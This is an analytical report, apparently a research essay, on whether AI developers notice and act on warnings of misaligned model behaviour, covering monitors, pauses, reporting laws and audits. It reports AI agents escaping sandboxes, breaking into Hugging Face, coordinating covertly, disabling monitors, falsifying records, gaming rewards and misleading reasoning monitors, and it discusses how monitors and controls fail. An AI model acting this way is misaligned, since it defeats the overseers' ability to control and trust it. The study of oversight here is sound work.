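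The two companies were counting different things. Codenotary included compliance problems and operational anomalies, and it has a commercial reason to find plenty of them. OpenAI counted only the alerts serious enough for its safety and security teams to review. People can review seven alerts a day carefully, but the figure doesn't show how many cases the monitor missed. OpenAI says the monitor flagged everything employees had separately reported, plus some incidents they had not. That is a fairly weak test, because employees report only what they notice.

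One way to keep the number down is to filter in stages. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists four automated layers before any human response. The lowest uses activation probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal computation. Above them are a language-model reviewer, an investigative agent and a further automated investigation.

In the invented example, a second layer that kept 90% of the true alarms and removed 99% of the false ones would leave about 8 true alarms and 10 false ones. The company would miss one serious case, but its staff would have 990 fewer false alarms to check. This works only if the layers make different mistakes. When Claude Mythos 5 wrote that its target was simulated, it misled a monitor that read its reasoning, and a second monitor reading the same text might well have made the same mistake.

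In *Scoop*, an Axios report based on unnamed sources, Mills (2026) wrote that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of episodes in which models had done something an outside evaluator would consider problematic. These included escapes from test environments, improvised message boards and attempts to bypass monitors. Some episodes happened in tests meant to provoke misbehaviour, and most were not known to have harmed anyone.

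Such large totals can come from small percentages because the companies carry out hundreds of thousands of test runs or more. Mills gives the example of Claude Opus 5.5, which tried to escape its test environment in 1.5% of runs on tasks that it could not solve any other way. At that rate, 200,000 such runs would produce 3,000 attempts.

A backlog of this size could persuade executives that misbehaviour is common, but it could also make it harder to find the few cases that matter most. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted in September that the company's review had been slower than it would have liked.

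### A warning shot is a conclusion

Fewer false alarms make it easier to find the serious case. People then still have to agree on what it means.

In *What Is an 'AI Warning Shot'?*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern argues that organisations often won't act on better evidence, because whether an event counts as a warning shot is a matter of interpretation. A warning shot by definition comes before any disaster. An early attempt at deception by a weak AI will also look amateurish, so anyone who wants to can call it a minor bug. People who say they will worry once there is a warning shot therefore haven't said what evidence would convince them.

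Gwern's example is Sydney, a persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot that threatened users in 2023. People found the threats funny because Sydney couldn't carry them out. Microsoft kept adjusting the system, people set Sydney's words to music, and similar behaviour in later models no longer seemed new. In Gwern's view, the patches didn't fix the underlying problem and made the next incident less alarming.

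Two reasonable people can draw different conclusions from the same incident if they start with different beliefs. Suppose a specialist puts the chance that a model has dangerous aims at 20% and an executive puts it at 1%. Both then learn of an incident that they consider ten times as likely if the model has such aims. The specialist should move to 71%, and the executive only to 9%. If stopping makes sense above 50%, the specialist will favour it and the executive will not. Three independent incidents of this strength would take the executive from 1% to 91%, but three that shared a flaw, such as all taking place in an obvious test, might be little stronger as evidence than one.

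Some campaigners for a pause in AI development conclude that they have to persuade the public before an incident happens. They imagine an AI system that runs intensive-care equipment and kills patients at several hospitals. The news would come out one hospital at a time, with one blaming a power cut and another a faulty update. By the time investigators found the real cause, most of the public would have lost interest. In the campaigners' view, people would understand such an event only if they already knew what it would mean. The launch of ChatGPT fits this idea, since nearly everyone it startled had believed that computers could not talk like that.

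This theory is hard to test because its measure of whether people were ready for a warning is whether they acted on it. It does make one useful prediction, that most policies adopted after a shock will have been written before it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are more pessimistic. In *Will there be warning shots?*, written in August 2025 to accompany their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that the warnings have already come and drawn little response. Models had lied to their developers, attempted blackmail and tried to escape in laboratory tests. Each behaviour appeared in the least worrying form possible, rarely and in a contrived setting, so each next step looked like a slight variation on something familiar.

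Yudkowsky and Soares also expect people to draw the wrong lesson from a real disaster. They argue that an AI capable of defeating humanity would not make a clumsy attempt first, so a survivable disaster would come from a much weaker system. If a terrorist used such a system to make a biological weapon, AI companies could reply that the real danger was misuse and that the world urgently needed better AI to defend itself.

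Yudkowsky and Soares use COVID-19 as their main evidence that large shocks don't guarantee good responses. Before the pandemic, some biosecurity experts already worried about accidents in laboratories that make viruses more infectious or more lethal. Researchers still debate whether such an accident caused the pandemic. Yudkowsky and Soares think even a remote chance that it did should have been enough to ban the riskiest work, but that work continued largely unrestricted around the world.

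Millions of deaths did not produce that ban, and the example is strong on that point. But the cause of those deaths is uncertain, so the example is a poor guide to how governments would react to a disaster that everyone blamed on AI. There was also some response short of a ban. Yudkowsky and Soares note that the United States seemed inclined to stop publicly funding such research.

In *Would catching your AIs trying to escape convince AI developers to slow down or undeploy?* (2024), Buck Shlegeris, who leads Redwood Research, imagined a company whose AIs do nearly all its research and which catches one of them clearly trying to escape. Safety staff would want to shut the model down, but others would argue that AIs often behave oddly and that a single case is weak evidence of the model's goals. He thought the company might well keep using the model, because competitors would be close behind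 and the AIs would be doing so much of the work.

### How the predictions did in 2026

OpenAI's conduct before the Hugging Face breach fits the pessimists' view. Its staff saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet, but the tests continued.

Later events fit this less well. OpenAI paused training more than once, and leading AI executives called for slower development and stronger regulation. The September pause is the closest thing so far to a test of Shlegeris's doubt, because it followed an agent getting around network filters during training rather than another break-in. But it came after two months of embarrassing disclosures, so the September evidence may not have been what persuaded the company. A company would also give up far more by stopping in his scenario, where the AIs do almost all the research.

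Gwern's point about conclusions has held up better. According to Mills, some people at OpenAI regard the breach as a one-off caused by unusual tests of an unreleased model, and they expect later incidents to be milder because controls have improved. Other executives and researchers have little confidence that companies can prevent all such behaviour, since agents find routes that no human had thought of. Cotra, who had read the transcripts, thought the breach might be the last major warning. More access to the July logs would not settle their disagreement about what will happen next.

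The September incident also shows that good evidence can achieve little without a working way to act on it. According to Tom's Hardware (*OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of AI security incidents*, 2026), the monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until engineers stopped it by hand, a delay that a more accurate monitor would not have shortened.

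### Evidence for people who don't read transcripts

One paragraph of a model's reasoning can alarm a specialist because she knows how unusual it is. An executive is more likely to ask whether it will happen again, how often, and what it would cost to fix. Government officials need evidence that they can explain to voters and that an independent expert can check.

An attack's technical sophistication matters little to the last group. In 2015 hackers cut off electricity to about 230,000 customers in Ukraine for a few hours. The attack was sophisticated, but it made little lasting impression outside the security profession. In 2021 criminals locked the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company. They never touched the pipeline's controls, but the company shut the pipeline down, drivers queued for petrol and the White House got involved.

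AI researchers shouldn't wait for a crisis as visible as queues at petrol stations. They can produce evidence that holds up better to scrutiny from people outside their field. Much of that work is detection research, although its purpose is to raise *r*.

A reproducible demonstration is the most direct kind of evidence. A sceptic can dismiss a transcript of a single bad run as a fluke. That objection is much weaker if researchers can restart the model from the same point a hundred times, change one detail at a time, and let the sceptic choose the details. Anthropic reran Mythos 5 in much this way, and the reruns changed the company's own account of its incidents.

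Skeptics can dismiss any demonstration in an artificial setting as contrived. Researchers could partly address this by asking an executive beforehand what result would make her delay a release. If the experiment then produces that result, she can still change her mind, but she can no longer say that nobody knew what result would justify a delay. This would also avoid the circularity that Gwern complains about.

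Causal explanations help for a different reason, because they give a manager something to change. Yudkowsky and Soares describe the fire that killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967. NASA's engineers traced it to a probable cause, damaged wiring insulation near a leaky coolant line, and found that the cabin's pure oxygen and flammable materials had made it worse. They could then redesign the spacecraft. AI developers, in contrast, mostly retrain a model until the bad behaviour becomes rare, without knowing what caused it.

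The investigation of the July breach got further than that criticism suggests. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 exercises in ExploitGym had never been solved by any model. These were 22% of the exercises but 93% of those that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved exercise was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one. Agents that were allowed to reason for longer were also more likely to join the board.

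OpenAI also gives an example of training that rewarded cheating. An agent had to recreate some software without seeing the original. It found a flaw that gave it access to the original, copied the answer and received a reward.

An executive can act on this evidence by removing impossible exercises and closing the loopholes that training rewards. This evidence still falls far short of the Apollo investigation. Hard exercises also keep agents working longer, so the data don't separate the effect of an impossible task from the effect of more time. Giving agents solvable and unsolvable tasks with the same limit on reasoning could separate the two. The findings also don't explain what changed inside the model. An incomplete explanation is risky because a manager who has deleted the 198 exercises may decide that the problem is gone.

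Most incident reports lack measured rates. METR scores each incident in its catalogue on two scales, one for how far the agent knowingly exceeded its task and one for what it did to avoid detection. The scores make the severity of the cases comparable, but nobody can calculate a rate from 44 incidents without knowing how many runs they came from. The rate matters a great deal to someone deciding on a release, because a failure that occurs once in a million runs would happen about ten times a day if the company expects ten million runs a day.

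Failure rates also need a margin of error. If a test finds no failures in 3,000 independent runs, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 1,000, at the usual 95% confidence level. A board that hears "zero failures" will probably assume the rate is much lower. If developers reported the same measure for every model, with the number of runs and the margin of error, directors could at least see whether the problem was growing.

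Nobody seems to have measured how much any of this would change decisions, but a fairly cheap study could. Researchers could describe the same incident to executives or officials as a single transcript, a repeated demonstration, a causal explanation or a rate, and compare their decisions, much as Dillon and Tinsley did with near misses. The choices would be hypothetical, but even a rough answer would help, because a detection project needs only a small effect on *r* to outperform one aimed directly at response.

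Whether better evidence leads to action depends on why people fail to act. It can help an engineer who closes a ticket because the last two alerts were false alarms, but it is much less useful to a head of security who already believes the warning and has a release deadline to meet.

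## Which arrangements get warnings acted on, and do they hold?

The head of security who believes a warning and still leaves the agent running until Thursday already has the evidence he needs. A rule requiring him to stop it, or a colleague who can overrule him, might change his decision. AI developers and lawmakers have introduced several such arrangements since 2025. Most are too new for anyone to know how well they work, and the best controlled test of this type of arrangement comes from hospitals.

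### Pre-set triggers

With a pre-set trigger, a company decides how to respond to a warning before it faces a release deadline. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI began writing a list of behaviours that staff must escalate, with a response for each level of severity. The list includes attempts to get past a boundary and unauthorised coordination between agents. The company is also setting thresholds for training runs, which determine whether staff contain a model at once, correct the problem during the run, or correct it before the next one.

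Such a list would have helped in June, when responders found agents using a message board and advised that the run could continue. Coordination between agents is now a reason to escalate, whatever the responder thinks of it. But OpenAI wrote the list after it learned about the message board. The company says that agents' behaviour can take forms that don't fit existing incident categories, so the next unexpected behaviour may not be on the list.

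Other triggers depend on what a model can do, even if it has done nothing wrong. On 7 August OpenAI determined that Astra might have reached Critical, the highest level of hacking ability in its Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks. This possibility was enough to trigger new requirements. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company had to monitor all use of Astra with tools, where its rules had previously covered only training and evaluations. Astra work also had to meet the strictest security standard, and a significant number of jobs stayed paused until staff had moved them to systems that met it.

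### What happened in 23 hospitals

Hospital patients often have an abnormal pulse, breathing rate or blood pressure for hours before their heart stops. In the 1990s Australian hospitals began setting up medical emergency teams, which any nurse or doctor could call when a patient met written criteria, such as a pulse above 140. Staff could also call the team just because they were seriously worried about a patient.

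Hillman and colleagues (2005) tested whether these teams worked in the MERIT trial, reported in *Introduction of the medical emergency team (MET) system*. They randomly assigned 12 Australian hospitals to introduce a team and 11 to carry on as before. They measured outcomes for two months, gave the first group four months to train staff and set up the system, and then compared the two groups for six months.

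| Per 1,000 admissions | Hospitals with the new team | Other hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Calls to an emergency team | 8.7 | 3.1 |
| Cardiac arrests, unexpected deaths and unplanned intensive care, combined | 5.31 | 5.86 |
| Cardiac arrests | 1.31 | 1.64 |
| Unexpected deaths | 1.06 | 1.18 |

Calls nearly tripled, but none of the differences in outcomes was statistically significant. One likely reason is that staff often didn't call. Among patients who met the written criteria and later went to intensive care, staff had called their hospital's response team for only 30%.

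The 30% figure leaves out patients who met the criteria and recovered on the ward, so it isn't the call rate for everyone who qualified. The trial also doesn't show that the teams were useless, because bad outcomes were rarer than the researchers had planned for, which made any benefit harder to detect. Cardiac arrests and unexpected deaths fell over the period in the two groups combined.

Later evidence is more favourable but mostly comes from weaker designs. When Chen and colleagues reanalysed the MERIT data in 2009, they found fewer cardiac arrests and unexpected deaths where staff made more of their calls early, but those hospitals may also be better in other ways. *Rapid response systems* (Maharaj and colleagues, 2015) pooled 29 studies and found 13% fewer deaths and 35% fewer cardiac arrests among adult patients in hospitals with such systems. Most of these studies compared a hospital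 before and after it introduced a team, so general improvements in care could explain some of the difference. A Cochrane review in 2021 gave more weight to the randomised trials and found low-certainty evidence of little or no effect on deaths.

The missing calls are the most useful finding for AI developers. A company can write good criteria, train its staff and give them a number to call, and they may still not call. A monitor that automatically pages the security team removes the need for someone to call, but the person who gets the page still has to decide what to do.

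### Who has to prove what

OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring finding something concerning. If the alert is for a likely violation of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams, which then have another 30 minutes to rule out a violation or pause the activity.

Suppose a company gets 100 alerts of this kind, of which 10 are real. In half an hour, staff confirm 4 of the real alerts and rule out 60 of the false ones. That leaves 36 unresolved, 6 of them real. If staff stop a run only when they can prove danger, they stop 4 of the 10 dangerous runs. If they let a run continue only when they can prove the alert false, they stop all 10, along with 30 harmless runs.

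The Columbia board criticised NASA for leaving engineers to prove in 2003 that the shuttle was unsafe, a reversal of the agency's usual requirement to prove that it was safe. The engineers needed pictures of the wing to show that it was unsafe, but couldn't get them.

The alert at OpenAI in June was true, so the responders could hardly have proved it false. Under the present rule they should have paused the run, but only if the alert had received the highest priority, and a network scan during a hacking exercise might well have ranked lower. The standard of proof could also drop over time, because a team that has just paused several harmless runs will be tempted to accept a weaker argument that the next alert is false.

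The rule also needs a shutdown that works. On 20 September an agent got around network filters. Even with a full 30-minute check of the alert, the run should have ended after about 48 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the run went on for hours. In August OpenAI had said it was building tools to halt whole classes of evaluation at once, and to end a run if nobody answered the page.

### Who may stop a run, and who may restart it

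OpenAI also plans to specify who can pause an activity, isolate systems, notify outsiders and approve a restart. Restart approval matters because an engineer who stops a run overnight achieves little if the project's manager can restart it in the morning. In July, OpenAI's hacking tests resumed two days after responders took the compromised service offline, when no one in charge yet understood what the agents had been doing.

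Someone with the authority to stop a run also needs time to find out what is happening. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) uses Anthropic's figures to show how few flagged transcripts people read. The company's monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week. Other AI systems filter and summarise these, and people read about 50, or one in every 2,000. If an incident produced 5,000 flags that a person had to read, clearing them at 50 a week would take nearly two years. The paper accepts that reviewers could presumably work faster in an emergency.

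Reading only 50 transcripts would be fine if they were the right ones. Anthropic says it has not extensively evaluated the summaries or the human review. Pistillo and colleagues suggest planting flaws to test the monitors and the people together. American airport security does something similar by projecting images of fictitious weapons onto the X-ray screens its staff watch.

The same method could test the executives who approve training runs and releases. A company could give them deliberately flawed proposals and count how many they reject. This would measure part of *r* directly, but the figure would probably be too high, since people are more careful when they suspect a test.

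There is some reason to expect worrying results from such a test. In one trial the paper cites, each person's AI agent had secretly been assigned an option to favour, and people chose that option 86% of the time. The figure would be more informative if we knew how often they would have chosen the same option without the agent. But as companies hand more of their research to AI, the person with authority to stop the work will increasingly depend on an AI system's account of whether there is a reason to stop it.

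Governments could hold some of this authority instead. Two bills introduced in the US House of Representatives on 23 July 2026 would create emergency powers over AI, one for the Secretary of Commerce and the other for the Secretary of Homeland Security. Officials have no release date to meet, but they would probably depend on the developer to tell them that something was wrong, and they might hear about it late.

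### Staff who report

Protected reporting lets an employee take a warning past a manager who has dismissed it. California's SB 53 forbids developers from punishing staff who report a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and tell directors about the reports every quarter.

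These protections cover only employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who found a message board for agents might not qualify. Even if she qualified, she would have to connect the message board to a catastrophe, and that connection was far from obvious in May.

The two OpenAI employees who asked for better monitoring before the breach reached senior executives, who put speed first. Protecting the employees from punishment would not have changed the executives' decision. The quarterly reports to directors might have, if the employees had used the formal channel and a director had asked about their request.

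Employees have more influence when many speak at once, especially if they are hard to replace. By November 2026, 1,386 people at the leading AI companies had signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open statement published in July. The chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic both called for a slower pace in September. By then there was pressure to slow down from the breach, the investigations and the staff, so nobody can say how much the statement contributed.

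### Reports that the law requires

In *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) compare three sets of rules that cover AI companies' internal use of models. They describe the California and New York laws as substantially identical in text, though New York gives developers less time to report an incident.

| Rules | Deadline for reporting a serious incident | Status |
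|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force |
| New York, RAISE Act | 72 hours | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| EU code of practice | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity | Applies only to companies that signed it |

SB 53's definition of an incident matters more than its reporting deadline. Most of its categories require a death or injury, or harm already caused by a catastrophic risk. The exception is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, which counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that the risk of catastrophe has materially increased.

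The Hugging Face breach injured nobody, so it would have to fit that last category. The agents did get around controls, and some falsified parts of their records. But a company's lawyers could still argue that the agents were trying to fool an automated scorer and that the risk of catastrophe had not materially increased. The warnings in May and June would have been even harder to fit into the category. In practice, SB 53 mostly requires companies to report harm after it occurs, rather than the earlier warnings that should have prevented it.

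A further weakness is that a company can't report what it hasn't noticed. In June an OpenAI agent got past restrictions on an Australian government website with Medicare statistics, and OpenAI told the authorities in September. OpenAI could still have met a 15-day deadline that ran from discovery if its staff found the incident only during the company's later review. By late October, OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. The commentary *What Also Happened* accuses the company of disclosing these cases slowly, but accepts that OpenAI had too many to sort through at once.

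Reports can still help other companies that are about to make the same mistake, as United Airlines' warning could have helped TWA. Anthropic reported its own break-ins nine days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, and similar incidents later came to light at Google and Meta. Some of these companies may have looked for such incidents only because OpenAI had disclosed one. If OpenAI had been required to circulate what it saw in May, they might have looked two months earlier.

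### Investigation by outsiders

After the breach, METR proposed that developers log every incident in which an agent acts against its users' intentions, and investigate the worst in depth. Independent researchers would lead or at least review these investigations. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, they would first establish what the model did, whether it tried to deceive anyone and whether it would have gone further in other circumstances. They would then look for the cause, including any training runs that had rewarded the behaviour, and judge whether the developer's planned fix would address it.

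This takes far more access than reading transcripts. The investigators would need to run the models themselves, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents. Ideally they would also retrain a model without certain data to see whether the behaviour disappeared. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months. It has an interest in the proposal because it is one of the few organisations that could do this work. But Anthropic's reruns of Mythos 5 overturned the company's first explanation, which shows why such access is worth having.

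Practice has fallen well short of the proposal. In its report on the July attack, METR (2026) says that OpenAI shared more data than it had to, and that this greatly strengthened the investigation. But the investigators had six days and could not examine how OpenAI's staff had responded. In November, METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Pistillo and colleagues, the public version left out most of the decisive evidence, and a planned check on how much computing power went to safety was dropped midway.

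Investigators also need someone to act on what they find. In a pilot review earlier in 2026, METR and Redwood Research found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two groups that it had since fixed every flaw affecting its production safeguards. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the groups had not verified this by late October.

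### What Anthropic promised, and what it dropped

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections. These included filters against requests for help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and stronger security against theft of the model. Anthropic applied them because it could not rule out that the model was dangerous enough to need them, as it had done for earlier models. It had not established that the model was that dangerous.

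That was a good precedent for acting on uncertain evidence, but acting was fairly easy in this case because the company could release the model on the day it announced the protections. About a week earlier, it had also narrowed its security standard, which no longer covered some employees who already had access to the systems that run its models. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research objected that a company shouldn't weaken a standard just before it has to meet it.

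At that time, Anthropic's policy also committed the company to pause development if it could not make a model adequately safe. Anthropic dropped this commitment in February 2026, in version 3.0 of the policy. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

Anthropic gave several reasons. Tests had not clearly shown whether models had crossed its thresholds, and governments had not acted as it had hoped. One company also could not achieve some of the protections it had planned for more capable models alone. Its most general argument was that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace.

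This argument has some force against a long pause by one company. Rivals would keep improving, and the company that stopped would lose much of its influence over the rest of the industry. But nearly every developer could use the same argument, and each would have to judge for itself whether it was far enough ahead to stop. A company that was behind would never have to pause, however dangerous its model, and even the leader would have an incentive to conclude that its lead was small.

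In its place, Anthropic promised regular risk reports and a published plan for improving its safeguards. These help outsiders see a warning, but they don't oblige the company to stop.

### Who stopped in 2026

Several companies changed their plans in 2026, though no law or public commitment seems to have forced them to. In the first case, a small one, OpenAI temporarily took an internal model offline to build new safeguards after the model had worked around its restrictions to finish tasks. The commentary *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems* praises the decision but warns that a company that patches each new problem without finding the underlying cause is only postponing a worse one.

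The larger stoppages came after the Hugging Face breach.

| Who stopped what | What prompted it | How long it lasted | What resumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, research runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access, July | The discovery that its agents had broken into Hugging Face | It varied from job to job | A limited way to run code came back fairly quickly, and other work followed case by case |
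| OpenAI, reinforcement learning on its latest models for release, August | The breach, and signs that Astra might have critical hacking ability | Two weeks | Training, with wider monitoring; its largest planned run waited until 28 August |
| Anthropic, external hacking tests and riskier training environments, August | Break-ins by its own models during tests | Several weeks for the training environments | Training in those environments |
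| OpenAI, training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, September | An agent that got around network filters and reached an outside chatbot | 11 days | Training from 1 October, without internet access |
| OpenAI, the release of GPT-6.1 Astra planned for October | Internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope | No return date announced | OpenAI's next major release was GPT-6.2 |

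OpenAI's shelved release is perhaps the best example of a company acting on a warning before any harm occurred. Reuters reported it on 28 September, citing The Wall Street Journal. The evidence came from OpenAI's own tests, and releasing the model would have earned money at a time when the company was seeking new investment. The case would be stronger evidence if OpenAI had published the test results and the threshold the model failed to meet. Without them, nobody outside the company can tell whether the same results would stop another release.

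In September, OpenAI also paused work on all of its most capable models, not only the one that had escaped. It decided not to resume training that model. It planned to start a new run with further improvements to alignment, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). The company had clearly learned something since July, when it patched one software flaw and restarted its tests within two days.

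Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI stressed the August measures were part of a broader tightening as models became more capable, not simply a reaction to the breach. In its own post, OpenAI gives a slightly different account and names the breach first. If growing capability was the main reason, we should expect similar pauses before future models, even without an incident.

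These pauses were also short enough for a developer to bear. OpenAI's two pauses in training lasted 25 days in total. Pistillo and colleagues estimate that AI capabilities double roughly every four months. At that rate, a rival that kept working would improve by about 15% in 25 days and by a factor of 2.8 in six months. OpenAI has accepted the shorter kind of pause, which it said came at great cost. No leading developer has yet accepted a pause on the scale of six months, and Anthropic withdrew the promise that might have required it to.

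OpenAI also decided for itself when each pause could end. Before resuming in October, it had teams of its own AI agents try to break out of the new environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, escaped from their sandboxes and reached the live internet, and staff then fixed the flaws. In a statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI said it found no route that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. This doesn't rule out routes that are harder to exploit, and the agents in July had been persistent.

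By December 2026, both companies were training and releasing models again. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November. In September, OpenAI, Anthropic and four other companies had signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls and outside auditors but is voluntary. The two bills on emergency powers had not become law by late November. A developer that saw another serious warning in December would still have decided largely for itself whether to stop.

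### Limits that apply without proof

All of this assumes that somebody has seen a warning. If a system hid its behaviour well, the 30-minute rule would never apply, staff would have nothing to report, and the legal deadlines would never start. After a visible disaster, outside investigators could still work out what had happened, but too late to prevent it.

Triggers based on capability tests also fail if a model underperforms on purpose, and tests of a model's aims may be no better. Pistillo and colleagues cite an experiment in which Anthropic deliberately trained a misaligned model, Hacker-Opus, that standard alignment tests failed to distinguish from the company's ordinary models. A company with a strict rule against releasing misaligned models could have released Hacker-Opus without breaking the rule.

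A trigger is harder to evade if it depends on facts the model can't easily influence, such as how much computing power was used to train it or whether it has internet access. OpenAI's monitoring rule partly works this way, because it covers every training run and evaluation with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. The company still has to judge how capable a model is, but the rule applies even if nobody suspects the model of anything.

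Companies could also treat missing monitoring records as an alert. OpenAI's agents have launched other agents with monitoring disabled, and a monitor that isn't running raises no alarm. If the system stopped any run with incomplete records, switching off the monitor would end the run. This wouldn't catch a model that fooled a working monitor, but it would remove the simplest way to avoid detection.

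Containment depends even less on knowing what a model intends. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes the "offline world" where the company now trains its most capable models, with several independent barriers between the model and the internet. Suppose monitors catch only 10% of a model's harmful attempts because it hides them well. Perfect responses to the alerts would prevent at most 10% of the harm. A barrier that blocks 70% of the attempts would prevent about 70% of the harm, even if nobody knew the model was making them.

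Limits on what AI agents may decide work in a similar way. A company could cap the computing power that agents can use without approval, and reserve some decisions for people, such as whether to weaken monitoring or deploy a new model internally. Anthropic has said it is considering requiring human approval for some decisions but hasn't said which. The cap would constrain even a model with hidden aims, as long as the model couldn't bypass it. Human approval is less reliable, because the person approving may be relying on a proposal and evidence that the model wrote.

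These limits also apply to models that aren't concealing problems. OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors, and says that its new security requirements have seriously delayed research. After a breach, a chief executive can justify the extra computing and delays to investors. That is much harder when tests find no problems, a rival is close behind and nothing has visibly gone wrong, but the situation would look the same if a model were successfully concealing a problem.

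A binding limit on all developers would remove much of this difficulty, since no company would fall behind competitors by following it. SB 53 and the RAISE Act instead require each developer to describe how it manages risk and to follow its own plan. Delaney and colleagues point out that neither law sets a minimum standard for what the plan must contain.
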